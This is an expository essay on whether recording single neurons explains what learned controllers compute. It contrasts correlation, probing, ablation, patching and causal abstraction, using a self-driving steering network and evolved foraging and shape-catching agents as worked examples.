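# Whether Watching Individual Neurons Explains What a Learned Controller Computes

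## Controllers, units and what counts as an explanation

A learned controller is a neural network that turns what an agent senses into what the agent does at each step. It may steer a car, make a robot walk or play a video game. Engineers train it on examples or rewards, or select it through simulated evolution, instead of writing its rules by hand. The result is a large collection of unlabeled numbers.

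People who want to know how such a network works often borrow a method from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats and worked out which patterns of light made each cell fire. Artificial neurons are far easier to record, since a researcher can store every neuron's activity at every moment. Researchers therefore often plot a neuron's activity while the controller is running and infer the neuron's function from the plot. This inference can be wrong, and testing it usually takes a second experiment, in which the researcher removes the neuron or overwrites its activity and observes what happens to the controller's behaviour.

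### A network that steers a car

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at Nvidia to map pixels from a single front-facing camera to steering commands. The only training signal was a human driver's steering angle. A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), describes a network of this kind called PilotNet. It has nine layers: one normalises the image, five are convolutional and three are fully connected. Its designers intended the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but training adjusts all the learned layers together, so there is no clear boundary between the part that finds features in the image and the part that steers.

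PilotNet outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives two advantages of this choice. The inverse radius describes the same turn in any car, whereas the turn produced by a given steering-wheel angle varies between cars. It is also zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite.

A unit, or neuron, is one element of such a network. It takes in numbers from other units, weights and combines them, and outputs one number, its activation. A convolutional layer runs the same computation at every position of the image, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. A channel might have high values wherever the image contains a lane marking, even though nobody programmed the network to look for them. Bojarski and colleagues report that their network learned to detect useful road features with only the steering angle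 as its training signal.

PilotNet computes each command from one image and keeps nothing from the previous one. A recurrent controller feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so one of its units can still represent the curvature of a bend that the camera no longer shows.

When any of these networks drives, its commands steer the car and so change what the camera sees next. This is called a closed loop. Recorded video has no such loop, because the next frame is the same whatever the network outputs.

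### Ways of looking at a unit

Suppose a researcher suspects that one unit of a steering network encodes road curvature. The quickest check is an activity trace, a plot of the unit's activation over time while the car drives, with the road's curvature drawn underneath. If the two lines rise and fall together, the researcher has more reason to think the unit encodes curvature.

A response field plots a unit's activation against an outside variable instead of time, such as the curvature or the position of an object in view. Researchers can build one by averaging the activations recorded at each curvature, or by showing the network artificial images that differ only in curvature. The two methods may give similar curves, but only the artificial images rule out the possibility that something else in the scene drives the unit. A related plot, the map over the trajectory, colours each point of the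 route by the unit's activation there.

The remaining habit is to correlate a unit's activation with the controller's output. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this for networks that had learned to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a moving cart. Each network had a layer of 400 units followed by one of 300, and they calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the chosen action over an episode. They took a high correlation to mean that the unit contributes only to control in one direction. They may be right, but a correlation cannot show that the unit contributes to control at all.

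### Five claims that a plot may seem to support

When a picture convincingly links a unit to some variable X, people tend to confuse different claims about that link. At least five are worth distinguishing.

1. *The unit covaries with X.* While the controller runs, the activation goes up and down together with X.
2. *The unit responds to X.* If a researcher changes X and leaves the rest of the scene alone, the activation changes.
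3. *A probe can decode X from the unit.* A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from activations. The claim holds if the probe predicts X well on new data.
4. *The behaviour depends on the unit.* Altering the activation alters what the controller does.
5. *The unit plays a stated part in an algorithm.* For example: the network estimates curvature, adds a correction for the car's distance from the lane centre and steers by the sum, and this unit holds the curvature estimate.

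Only the claim about an algorithm explains what the network computes. The other claims can all be true of a unit even if we don't know what it does in the computation.

Tests of what a unit does can also disagree. On a track where trees line every bend, a unit that detects trees will covary with curvature, and a probe will decode curvature from it, but bending the road without adding trees won't change the unit's activation. Conversely, if a unit's activation is always 1 and multiplies the steering signal, its trace is flat and a probe gets nothing from it. Removing that unit still drops the steering to zero, so a flat trace is poor evidence that a unit does nothing.

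Decodability causes the most confusion, perhaps because a probe with high accuracy looks like a discovery about the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also have picked up something that correlates with X, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that researchers can successfully probe a representation that has no causal role.

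In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place interpretability claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next one up. Covariation and decodability are evidence of association only. Showing dependence requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues argue that even a successful intervention shows only the effect of that particular manipulation under the tested conditions, not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism.

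Published work does not always stay within these limits. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often used ablation effects and similar measures in place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, but two human coders found a similar pattern in a further check of thirty papers, although the exact counts varied with the coding rules.

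### Removing, replacing and copying activations

An ablation, or lesion, removes a unit's influence. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled, since an activation of 0 has no special meaning. Resampling substitutes the unit's activation on another input, which is at least a value the unit really produces.

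In activation patching, the researcher chooses that other input deliberately. They run the network on a source input, store the unit's activation, copy it into a run on a different input and check whether the behaviour changes to match the source run. Patching between pictures of the same road in sun and in rain finds units through which the weather affects behaviour. To find units that matter for direction, the researcher can instead patch between a left bend and a right bend in the same light. In both cases, patching misses whatever the two scenes have in common.

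Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value while the controller runs. It can serve as a lesion, if the value is 0, or push the controller into doing something. Researchers can also combine it with patching. When a patch overwrites a unit, the units that take input from it normally recompute their activations, and the researcher sees the total effect of the change. If the researcher clamps those later units at their original values, only the direct route to the output remains open.

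For any of these interventions, Barez and colleagues define the effect as a difference:

effect = performance of the intact network − performance under the intervention

A positive effect means the intervention reduced performance, and a negative effect means the network performed better without the unit. Researchers can measure performance with any score, such as steering accuracy or distance driven, and the choice of score may change the result.

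A unit or set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network carries the wrong activations. To test necessity, researchers usually copy an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run that shows it, and check whether the behaviour breaks down. To test sufficiency, they copy in the opposite direction and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. According to Barez and colleagues, a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

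### Checking an algorithm against the network

Necessity and sufficiency still concern dependence. Testing a claim about an algorithm requires deriving predictions about interventions from it, and causal abstraction is the standard theory of how to do this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the theory as a guard against "just-so" stories, plausible accounts of a network that have no connection to how it works.

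The procedure starts from a high-level account, which is a small causal model with a few named variables, and a translation that assigns each variable to some part of the network. The account is a correct abstraction if intervening on a variable in the account gives the same result as making the matching intervention in the network and then translating the outcome:

translation of (network under the intervention) = account under the matching intervention

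*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses a network that adds three integers. One possible account is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. If a certain group of units holds x + y, it should hold 3 on the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 on the input 4, 5, 6. Copying the group's activations from the second run into the first should then change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the network is not using that group's activations as x + y, however well a probe can read the sum from them.

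Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the account agree, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that 100% accuracy means the account abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score means it does so approximately, to the degree the number indicates.

Even full agreement leaves some doubt about whether the network implements the proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a good fit as necessary but not sufficient, and cite work showing that several algorithms can fit one network. Behaviour alone is even weaker evidence. Sun and Toneva built 600 networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and compare, others count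 duplicates, and all are right at least 96% of the time.

### Two units at a bend

A steering network with two units, A and B, serves as a numerical example. Both units receive a curvature signal, which is 0 on a straight road and positive on bends to the right. At one bend the signal is 0.4, so A and B are both 0.4, and the correct steering output is also 0.4. Performance is minus the steering error, so the intact network scores 0.

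The output can be wired as a sum circuit, which computes A + 0·B, or as a max circuit, which computes max(A, B), the larger of the two activations.

| Intervention | Output, sum circuit | Output, max circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Zero A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Zero B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 |

In the sum circuit, B passes every observational test. Its trace matches the steering at every bend, its response field is a straight line, and a probe reads the curvature from it without error. B also responds to curvature in the full sense. But the weight on B is 0, so removing B has an effect of 0, while removing A has an effect of 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4. No plot can distinguish the two units, because their activations are identical.

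The size of A's effect depends on the value that replaces it. If the average curvature of the route is 0.1, mean ablation produces an error of 0.3. Resampling from a sharper bend with curvature 0.6 produces an error of 0.2 in the other direction, and resampling from another bend with curvature 0.4 produces no error.

In the max circuit, the same lesions mislead in the opposite way. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, which might suggest that neither unit matters, but removing both brings the output to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a stock example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller argues that redundancy makes such cases far more likely in neural networks than in everyday life, although at the time of writing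 nobody had demonstrated a simultaneous case like this in a large language model. A related, better-documented case is the backup component, which does little until another component fails. Backups tend to compensate only partly (Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%), so removing the original component usually still has a visible effect.

A lesion that has no effect is therefore ambiguous. Lesioning B changes nothing in either circuit, but B is useless in the sum circuit and a fully competent spare in the max circuit. Mueller's remedies distinguish the two cases. One is to lesion B after A is already gone, which has no further effect in the sum circuit but lowers the output by 0.4 in the max circuit. Another is to inject activity by setting B to 0.4 on a straight road and seeing whether the car turns. It does in the max circuit, so B is sufficient there without being necessary. If the output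 were the smaller of the two activations, each unit would be necessary at the bend but neither would be sufficient alone.

Searching for redundancy takes much more computation as the groups of units tested get larger. A layer of 400 units has 79,800 pairs and far more triples. The number of combinations is also a problem for methods such as Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over all combinations of intact and removed units.

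There is also an algebraic reason why single-unit tests fall short. An account on which the output is always 0.4 fits the max circuit's first three rows in the table. So does this one:

output = 0.4 − 2.5 · (A − 0.4) · (B − 0.4)

The added product is zero whenever either unit keeps its original value, so no test that changes one unit at a time can detect it. Only zeroing both units detects it, and in that case the formula gives the correct value, 0. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyze this problem in general, including when one component feeds the other. For simple linear connections and formulas up to the third degree, they show that patching one component at a time cannot detect 30% of the possible variation with two components and 71.4% with five. These percentages don't show how large the hidden interaction is in a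 given network. When they measured it directly for a well-studied pair of components in the language model GPT-2 small, altering the upstream component changed the downstream one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

Causal abstraction handles the miniature network better. The account to test is that one variable holds the curvature and the output equals that variable. In the sum circuit, the account passes every swap if the variable corresponds to A. For example, copying A from a bend of 0.2 into the run at 0.4 changes the output to 0.2, as predicted. If the variable corresponds to B, the same swap leaves the output at 0.4 and the account fails, despite B's perfect correlation with the curvature. In the max circuit, copying A from the bend of 0.2 has no effect, but copying it from a bend of 0.6 changes the output to 0.6, as predicted. Over random pairs of different bends,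 the account is right when the source bend is the sharper of the two, so its accuracy is 50%, which is a fair description of a unit that can set the output alone but whose value often makes no difference.

In the max circuit, the effect of a lesion also depends on the direction of the bend. Left-hand bends have negative values, so at −0.4, A = B = −0.4. Zeroing either unit then gives max(0, −0.4) = 0, a complete loss of steering, although the same lesion has no effect on right-hand bends. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) recommends treating every reported effect as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, because changing either set changes the claim.

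### What the closed loop adds

So far the car has stood still at one bend. Once it drives, an intervention changes the action, which changes the view, so the network computes its next action from inputs it would otherwise never have received.

A crude model shows the consequences. PilotNet's training images included simulated off-centre positions, paired with commands that steer the car back to the middle of the lane. In the model, A and B therefore each carry the curvature plus a correction for drift, 0.4 + d, where d starts at 0 and grows at each step by half the amount by which the steering falls short of 0.4. If A is set to zero in the sum circuit, the output is 0 at every step, the car drifts towards the outside of the bend, and d climbs to 0.2 and then 0.4. The activation of B rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. B receives nothing from A and sends nothing to the wheels, but its activation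 changes after the lesion because the camera's view has changed. Anyone comparing the traces before and after might wrongly conclude that A normally suppresses B.

Feedback can hide the effect of milder damage. Suppose a lesion takes 0.1 off the steering output. The car steers at 0.3 instead of 0.4, drifts, corrects to 0.35, then to 0.375, and settles close to 0.4, slightly off the lane centre. The lesion has an effect of 0.1 when measured on the immediate action, but zero when the score is whether the car stayed on the road for the whole drive. The effect on the whole episode can also be larger than the effect on the immediate action, as when a small error at the wrong moment drops a balanced pole and ruins the rest of the episode.

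To measure how a lesion changes the immediate action, researchers can record the inputs from an intact run, replay them to the lesioned network and compare the two sets of commands step by step. This isolates what the unit contributes in the situations the intact controller encounters. Scoring a whole episode run with the lesioned network shows whether task performance suffers, including the effects of any drift and recovery. A controller can score just as well after a lesion even if it computes something different at nearly every step.

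Meyes and colleagues clamped between 5% and 90% of a layer's units to zero for whole episodes and compared the total reward with that of the intact network. When the task was only to keep a pole balanced, clamping up to half of the first layer generally made no difference. In the tasks that began with a swing-up, clamping 30% of that layer lowered the reward in most cases and raised it in a few. The researchers suggest that spare capacity or redundancy may explain why some units could be removed without harm, but reward alone is not enough to tell which.

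Meyes and colleagues also compared activity in the damaged and intact networks. In one failed run, the activity departed slightly from the intact pattern during the swing-up and completely soon afterwards, as the pole fell. In another, the pole ended up spinning at high speed until the episode ended. Removing units 100 to 119 of the first layer, one of the lesions that made the network fail, also strengthened the correlation between the remaining units and the action. They treat the altered correlations as a sign of how the units share the computation. However, some of the change may arise because a failing controller faces different situations. The comparison cannot show how much, because each network's activity was recorded in its own episode. Replaying the intact network's inputs through the damaged network would allow this to be measured.

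Patching over many steps has the same problem. Once the patched car leaves the path of the source run, the copied activations correspond to a different stretch of road. In a recurrent controller, the copied values also persist in the network's memory, so even a single-step patch can affect later commands both through the memory and through the changed view. Patching one step and reading only the next command avoids both complications, but it doesn't show what the unit does over the whole drive.

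## Two evolved agents small enough to trace neuron by neuron

The complications of the closed loop, a changed view and a lingering memory, are easiest to follow in a network small enough for a researcher to track every neuron. Around 2000, several research groups evolved such networks in simulation. They generated random connection weights, let each resulting agent act in a simple world, and derived the next generation from the highest-scoring agents. Two of the agents they analysed in most detail are a forager that searches a grid for food and a catcher that moves under falling circles and away from falling diamonds.

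### A neuron that switches between exploring and grazing

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved foragers in a walled arena of 30 by 30 cells. It contains 250 items of poison, scattered everywhere, and 30 items of food, all in a 10-by-10 food zone in the south-western corner. An agent starts at a random place and has 150 time steps. Its score is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items, divided by 30, so a perfect run scores 1.

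Each agent has four probes that detect items in its own cell and the three cells ahead but don't distinguish food from poison. A fifth probe, for smell, does distinguish them, but only for the item directly under the agent, and it gives a random reading over an empty cell. Some agents also have a position sensor that supplies their coordinates. None has a sensor for the direction it faces.

The controller is a recurrent network of 15 to 50 neurons. All except the sensory neurons are binary, either firing (1) or silent (0), and all of these binary neurons connect to one another. Neurons that are neither sensory nor motor are interneurons. After 10,000 to 30,000 generations, the most successful agents alternated between exploring and grazing. When exploring, an agent moves in straight lines, turns at walls and passes by items to its side. When grazing, it turns towards such items and stays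 within a small area. Agents mostly explore outside the food zone and graze inside it.

To find out what controls the switch, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues mapped each neuron's response field by averaging its activity at every cell of the arena. They also lesioned neurons by clamping them and measured the agent's behaviour. In the successful agents they found an interneuron that was usually active far from the food zone and silent inside it. Clamping this neuron on made the agent explore, and clamping it off made the agent graze, wherever the agent was. They called it a command neuron, the biological term for a single nerve cell that triggers a whole pattern of behaviour.

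Their measurements for two agents, averaged over 2,000 runs, show the effect of each clamp:

| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Share of items at its side that it turns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | free | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| With position sensor | clamped on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| With position sensor | clamped off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
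| Without position sensor | free | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| Without position sensor | clamped on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| Without position sensor | clamped off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

Clamping the neuron off (a zero ablation) roughly doubles the time an agent needs to find the food. That result alone has many possible explanations, including general damage to navigation. With the neuron clamped on, the agent finds the zone as fast as it does without clamping but is slow to return once it leaves. Together, the two results are good evidence that the neuron acts as a switch. The switching is less complete in the agent without a position sensor, which still turns to 17.1% of the items at its side when the neuron is on.

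### The same map from two different computations

In both kinds of agent, a plot of the command neuron's activity over the arena looks like a map of the food zone, which could mean that the neuron encodes location. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this by moving the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. In the agent with a position sensor, the map stayed where it was. The agent kept grazing in the south-western corner, where there was no longer food, and its score fell to nearly zero. In the agent without a position sensor, the map moved with the food. When the arena had two food zones, the map showed two quiet patches.

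The second agent's neuron therefore responds to eating rather than to location, and its place-like map is a by-product of where the meals happen. A meal inhibits the neuron strongly enough to silence it. Its input then fluctuates, because the poison is placed at random and the smell readings are random, until it crosses the firing threshold, which is about one standard deviation above the average input. A connection from the neuron back to itself then keeps it firing until the next meal. The silent periods last 4.74 steps on average. Inside the food zone, the next meal usually comes soon enough to keep the agent grazing.

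A map averaged over all facing directions can also hide detail in an agent that does use its coordinates. In the agent with a position sensor, the quiet region stretches further east when the agent faces east and further north when it faces north. The agent therefore keeps grazing for a while after leaving the food zone, which makes it more likely to turn back.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then replaced the memory-driven command neuron with an explicit rule, leaving the rest of the evolved network unchanged. The neuron stops firing after every meal and resumes with probability *p* at each step if the agent senses a wall, and with probability *q* otherwise. The best version of the rule, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, scored 0.39. The top evolved agent scored 0.42, and its own command neuron resumed firing with probability 0.51 at walls and 0.08 elsewhere. A two-parameter rule therefore recovers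 most of the performance, which is much stronger evidence for the account of what the neuron computes than its activity map is. However, similar scores don't show whether the rule and the neuron switch at the same moments.

The rule also leaves out the source of the randomness, the poison. When the researchers removed all of it, which should have made foraging easier, performance dropped by 10%. Without the fluctuations that the poison causes, the neuron's average activity no longer rose steadily with the time since the last meal, so part of the timing mechanism was outside the agent.

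### Neurons that a single lesion misses

In one of the simplest successful agents, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped each interneuron in turn to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron significantly reduced fitness. The other interneurons still matter as a group, because their combined activity supplies the fluctuating input on which the memory depends and sets the baseline input of other neurons. The researchers found it useful to picture all of them as one constant neuron, but they warn that an actual network reduced in this way would not work. Clamping neurons one at a time cannot detect their joint contribution, but lesioning several at once can, as the next section describes.

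In the same agent, the binary command neuron has a large effect because, when it fires, it adds a fixed set of weights to the inputs of the motor neurons. This changes how the sensors drive the motors, so a single network contains two different controllers. The agent's ability to tell food from poison doesn't depend on the command neuron. It relies on direct connections from the sensory neurons to the motor neurons, and it survived every manipulation of the interneurons.

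In *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a review of the field, Ruppin (2001) compares these findings with command neurons in crayfish, lobsters, crabs and the sea slug *Aplysia*, where food arousal also affects the cells, but cautions that the animal cells depend on chemical signals that the model lacks. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues put the food zone in the middle of the simulated arena, the evolved agents walked in diagonals and still appeared to switch between modes, but no single neuron was responsible. Searching for a command neuron therefore succeeds only if evolution happens to have concentrated the switch in one place.

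### An agent that catches circles

The second agent has fewer neurons than most of the foragers, but its neurons are harder to follow because their activity changes continuously. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) describes the agent at a level of detail that few controllers have received since.

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while an object falls towards it. It senses the object with seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and the closer the object is when it crosses a ray, the stronger the signal. Circles are 30 units wide, and diamonds, with sides of 30 units, are about 42.4 units wide from corner to corner. During evolution, agents scored higher for ending up directly under circles and far from diamonds.

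Seven sensory neurons, one per ray, feed five interneurons, numbered 8 to 12. The interneurons connect to one another and drive two motor neurons, for 14 neurons in total. The network is mirror-symmetric, so 8 is the counterpart of 12 and 9 of 11, with 10 in the middle. Each neuron obeys the equation

τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here sᵢ is the neuron's internal state, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j, gⱼ is a gain, θⱼ is a bias that sets how easily neuron j becomes active, and Iᵢ is input from a ray. The function σ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ determines how quickly the neuron responds to its input. If an isolated neuron at rest starts receiving a constant input of 1, its state rises to 0.63 after a time τᵢ and to 0.95 after 3τᵢ. A neuron's activity therefore depends on what the agent saw a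 little earlier as well as what it sees now.

The best agent scored 97.08% over 10,000 random trials. It centres the object in its view, sweeps back and forth beneath it, then either settles under it or moves away. Beer checked which feature separates the two responses by adding the diamond's corners to a circle one at a time. A corner on the left or the right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing at the agent made very little difference. Tests with ellipses, wedges and lines confirmed that width is the main cue, with the boundary at about 33 units.

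### From the whole system down to the neurons

Beer treats the agent and its environment as one system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Because 16 dimensions are impossible to picture, Beer plotted only the two positions and the output of interneuron 9. Trials that begin with the object on the left form one bundle of curves, and trials that begin with it on the right form another. The bundles cross each time the agent sweeps under the object. For circles, they cross three times and then merge at the midline, which means the agent catches the circle. As objects get wider, the whole pattern shifts earlier in the fall, until the bundles no longer merge and the agent avoids the object.

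This picture explains why the agent wrongly catches some shapes slightly narrower than a diamond. At that width, the bundles merge at their third crossing. If this is right, diamonds even wider than those used in evolution should produce two more ranges of mistaken catches, one for the second crossing and one for the first. This prediction doesn't depend on any claim about what individual neurons do. Beer tested it and found both ranges, at widths of about 47.7 to 54.5 units and from about 59 units upwards.

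The next level of analysis considers the agent separately from its environment. Beer held an object still at each point in the field of view, let the network settle, and recorded the speed at which the agent would end up moving. These speeds form a response field for the whole agent. In some regions of the field the agent is driven towards the object, in others it is driven away, and in a central region the settled speed is zero. Circles end up trapped in that region. For diamonds, the regions that drive the agent away are larger and reach higher, so the agent moves aside before it can settle.

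Beer explained this field at the level of neurons, from their connections. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side. The central region arises because inhibition outweighs excitation when an object crosses the five central rays or all seven, and all four interneurons fall silent, leaving nothing to move the agent. Each interneuron also has its own effect on the motors, and the sum of the four effects closely matches the whole agent's response field, so reading single neurons worked well up to this point.

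Beer expected interneuron 10 to be off most of the time and to matter little, because it has a high threshold, inhibits itself, and receives strong inhibition or only very weak excitation from the sensory neurons. Removing it lowered the score for avoiding diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%. The score for catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%, because the neuron has a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour. Beer considered the drop small enough to leave the neuron out of the rest of the analysis, but the shortfall from a perfect score on circles more than doubled, from 4.92 to 11.23 points. A researcher who removed the neuron and tested only diamonds would have concluded that it did not matter.

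### Why static response fields were not enough

A response field assigns one value to each position of the object, but in parts of this agent's view there is no single value. Suppose two neurons each receive a constant input of 4 and inhibit each other with a weight of −8, with gains of 1 and biases of 0. The equation then has two stable solutions. In one, the first neuron's output is 0.98 and the second's is 0.02, and in the other the values are reversed. Which solution the pair reaches depends on which neuron was more active beforehand. Beer found this multistability in several regions of the view, where it results mainly from mutual inhibition between interneurons such as 8 and 12. In these regions, the same object at the same position can lead to different movements.

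A settled response also describes the agent only if the neurons have time to settle, and during a trial the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving. The field directs the agent towards the midline, but the neurons respond slowly to the changed view, so the agent overshoots, turns back and overshoots again. This delay causes the sweeps. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, which brought the agent closer to its settled responses, its ability to discriminate dropped sharply.

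Beer compared four trials in which the object passed through the central region: a normal catch of a circle, a mistaken avoidance of a circle, a normal avoidance of a diamond and a mistaken catch of a diamond. The response field gives zero speed in all four. The agent came to rest in two trials, and in the other two the object left the region before the network settled. The outcome depended on the network's state when the object entered the region and on the path the object then took.

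This dependence on history also makes it hard to say when the agent chooses. Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at later and later moments in the fall and recorded whether the agent caught or avoided the object. The outcome flipped back and forth several times as the swap came later, whereas a single moment of decision would have produced only one change. A researcher looking for the neuron that encodes the decision would therefore have had no fixed moment to examine. The agent was largely committed to catching a circle during its first sweep, uncommitted during later sweeps, and committed again each time it reversed direction.

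### Cutting one connection at the right moment

The strongest evidence for Beer's account comes from a prediction that combines the response fields with the timing. Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps from left to right. It normally stops firing when the object crosses into the right half of the view, where sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it, but on the final sweep before a catch it stops early. Beer traced this to interneuron 12, which becomes active as the object approaches the midline, strongly inhibits interneuron 9 and drives the motors the opposite way.

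If that is why the agent stops, then cutting the connection from neuron 12 to interneuron 9 just as the object enters the central region should make the agent avoid an object it would otherwise catch. Beer made the cut in circle trials that began on the agent's right. Interneuron 9 stayed active about as long as it had in earlier sweeps, and the agent moved past the circle. It then avoided the circle much as it would a diamond, but one sweep later than usual.

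A brief cut leaves the agent's earlier sweeps intact and changes one step of the proposed mechanism. Interneuron 12 is also active earlier in these trials, so a permanent cut would probably have altered those sweeps too, and the agent might have missed the circle for some other reason.

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a course paper at MIT, Paul Fitzpatrick studied a similar agent evolved from Beer's earlier description of the task. The activation of all five interneurons correlated with the object's width, as expected when every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron. Someone reading the traces could have called any of them a width detector. Fitzpatrick then intervened by giving each interneuron a brief "kick" at different times. Kicks to three of them had little effect at any time. Kicks to the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only between about steps 50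 and 100. These two were neurons 2 and 5 when the object started on the right, and their mirror images, 4 and 1, when it started on the left.

Fitzpatrick studied the sensors in a similar way. Blinding one sensor at a time gave ambiguous results, because a blinded agent also has trouble approaching and following the object. Fitzpatrick instead made a single sensor "see" a diamond while the others saw a circle, or the reverse, so that its signal changed only where the shape made a difference. Two of the seven sensors mattered. A circle leaves a gap between their periods of activity, while a diamond makes those periods overlap. Fitzpatrick could shift the agent from full attraction to full avoidance by artificially changing the length of the gap. This is close to a complete account of how the agent measures width.

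### Two neurons that serve two tasks

If a neuron's role can change within a trial, it can also change between tasks. In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) gave two tasks to an agent with the same body as Beer's. It had to catch circles while avoiding horizontal lines, and to balance a pole attached to its centre. The agent senses the pole with the same seven rays. It receives no signal indicating which task it faces, and its connection weights never change.

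The tasks require different skills. Agents evolved only to balance the pole were no better than random ones at telling circles from lines, and those evolved only to tell circles from lines were barely better than random at balancing. For either task alone, the smallest successful network had two interneurons. Candadai and Izquierdo found that two were also enough for both tasks. Their best agent scored 95.8% on catching and avoiding and 95.4% on balancing. Both interneurons therefore serve both tasks. Removing either would presumably spoil both, so researchers could not use lesions to assign each neuron to one task.

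Candadai and Izquierdo looked for reuse at three levels. The first is structure, meaning the neurons and connections, which the tasks share completely. The second is attractors, the states the network settles into when its input stays fixed. The tasks share some of these but not all. The third is the network's changing activity while the agent is behaving. During part of each task, the inputs to the interneurons, their outputs and the outputs of the motor neurons were practically the same whether the agent was tracking a circle or balancing the pole.

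The traces are the same in both tasks, but in one the agent keeps the circle on the outermost ray, and in the other it keeps the pole swinging near the centre of its view. Candadai and Izquierdo attribute the difference to the agent's earlier movements in each task, which brought the object to one ray or the other. A reader could tell which task the agent was performing if the ray signals were plotted next to the neural activity, but not from the neural activity alone.

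### Does the agent represent anything?

Beer also drew a conclusion about representation that proved more controversial than the mechanism. The interneurons are active several times in both circle and diamond trials, and Beer found no circle detectors, no corner detectors and no combination of interneuron activity that represents width. Beer argues that even when damage to one element causes a specific error, this shows at most that the element has a role in the dynamics, not that it represents anything.

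In *Making Room for Representation*, a commentary printed with Beer's paper, Bullock (2003) asks whether this kind of analysis could have found a representation if there had been one. If describing a system by its trajectories makes even a conventional symbol-processing program appear to have no representations, then failing to find any in Beer's agent is not evidence that it lacks them. Bullock adds that an internal representation may not match any category a human observer would think to look for.

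Ordinary recording can find a simple detector when there is one, which removes part of this worry. One of the agents Fitzpatrick evolved for the task had a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. A code spread over several neurons is harder to rule out, but Beer's object swaps come close to testing for one. Just after a diamond turns into a circle, the network is still in the state the diamond produced but receives input from a circle. At some swap times the outcome followed the earlier object, so something carried information about that object forward. The information could have been in the neurons' states or in the agent's position, which also carries over. Separating the two would require copying the neurons' states from a diamond trial into a circle trial with the agent at the same position.

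Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, objects to how Beer identifies decisions. Beer's test counts a decision as made only when the agent can no longer reverse it, whereas people often decide firmly and then change their minds. The objection has some force, since the flips in Beer's data could equally be a series of decisions. Clark also doubts that the approach will extend to more complex agents. A child playing the same game may know that a move is wrong while making it. Explaining this seems to require distinguishing what the child judges from what the child does, whereas Beer's agent has only its movements.

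Another commentary, de Pinedo and Noble's *Mind/body problems?*, accepts Beer's case against representations but points out that someone given only the equations would not easily discover that the agent catches circles. Beer's analysis relies on that description throughout, from the choice of test objects to the score. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer agrees that the mathematics of dynamical systems is not by itself a scientific theory.

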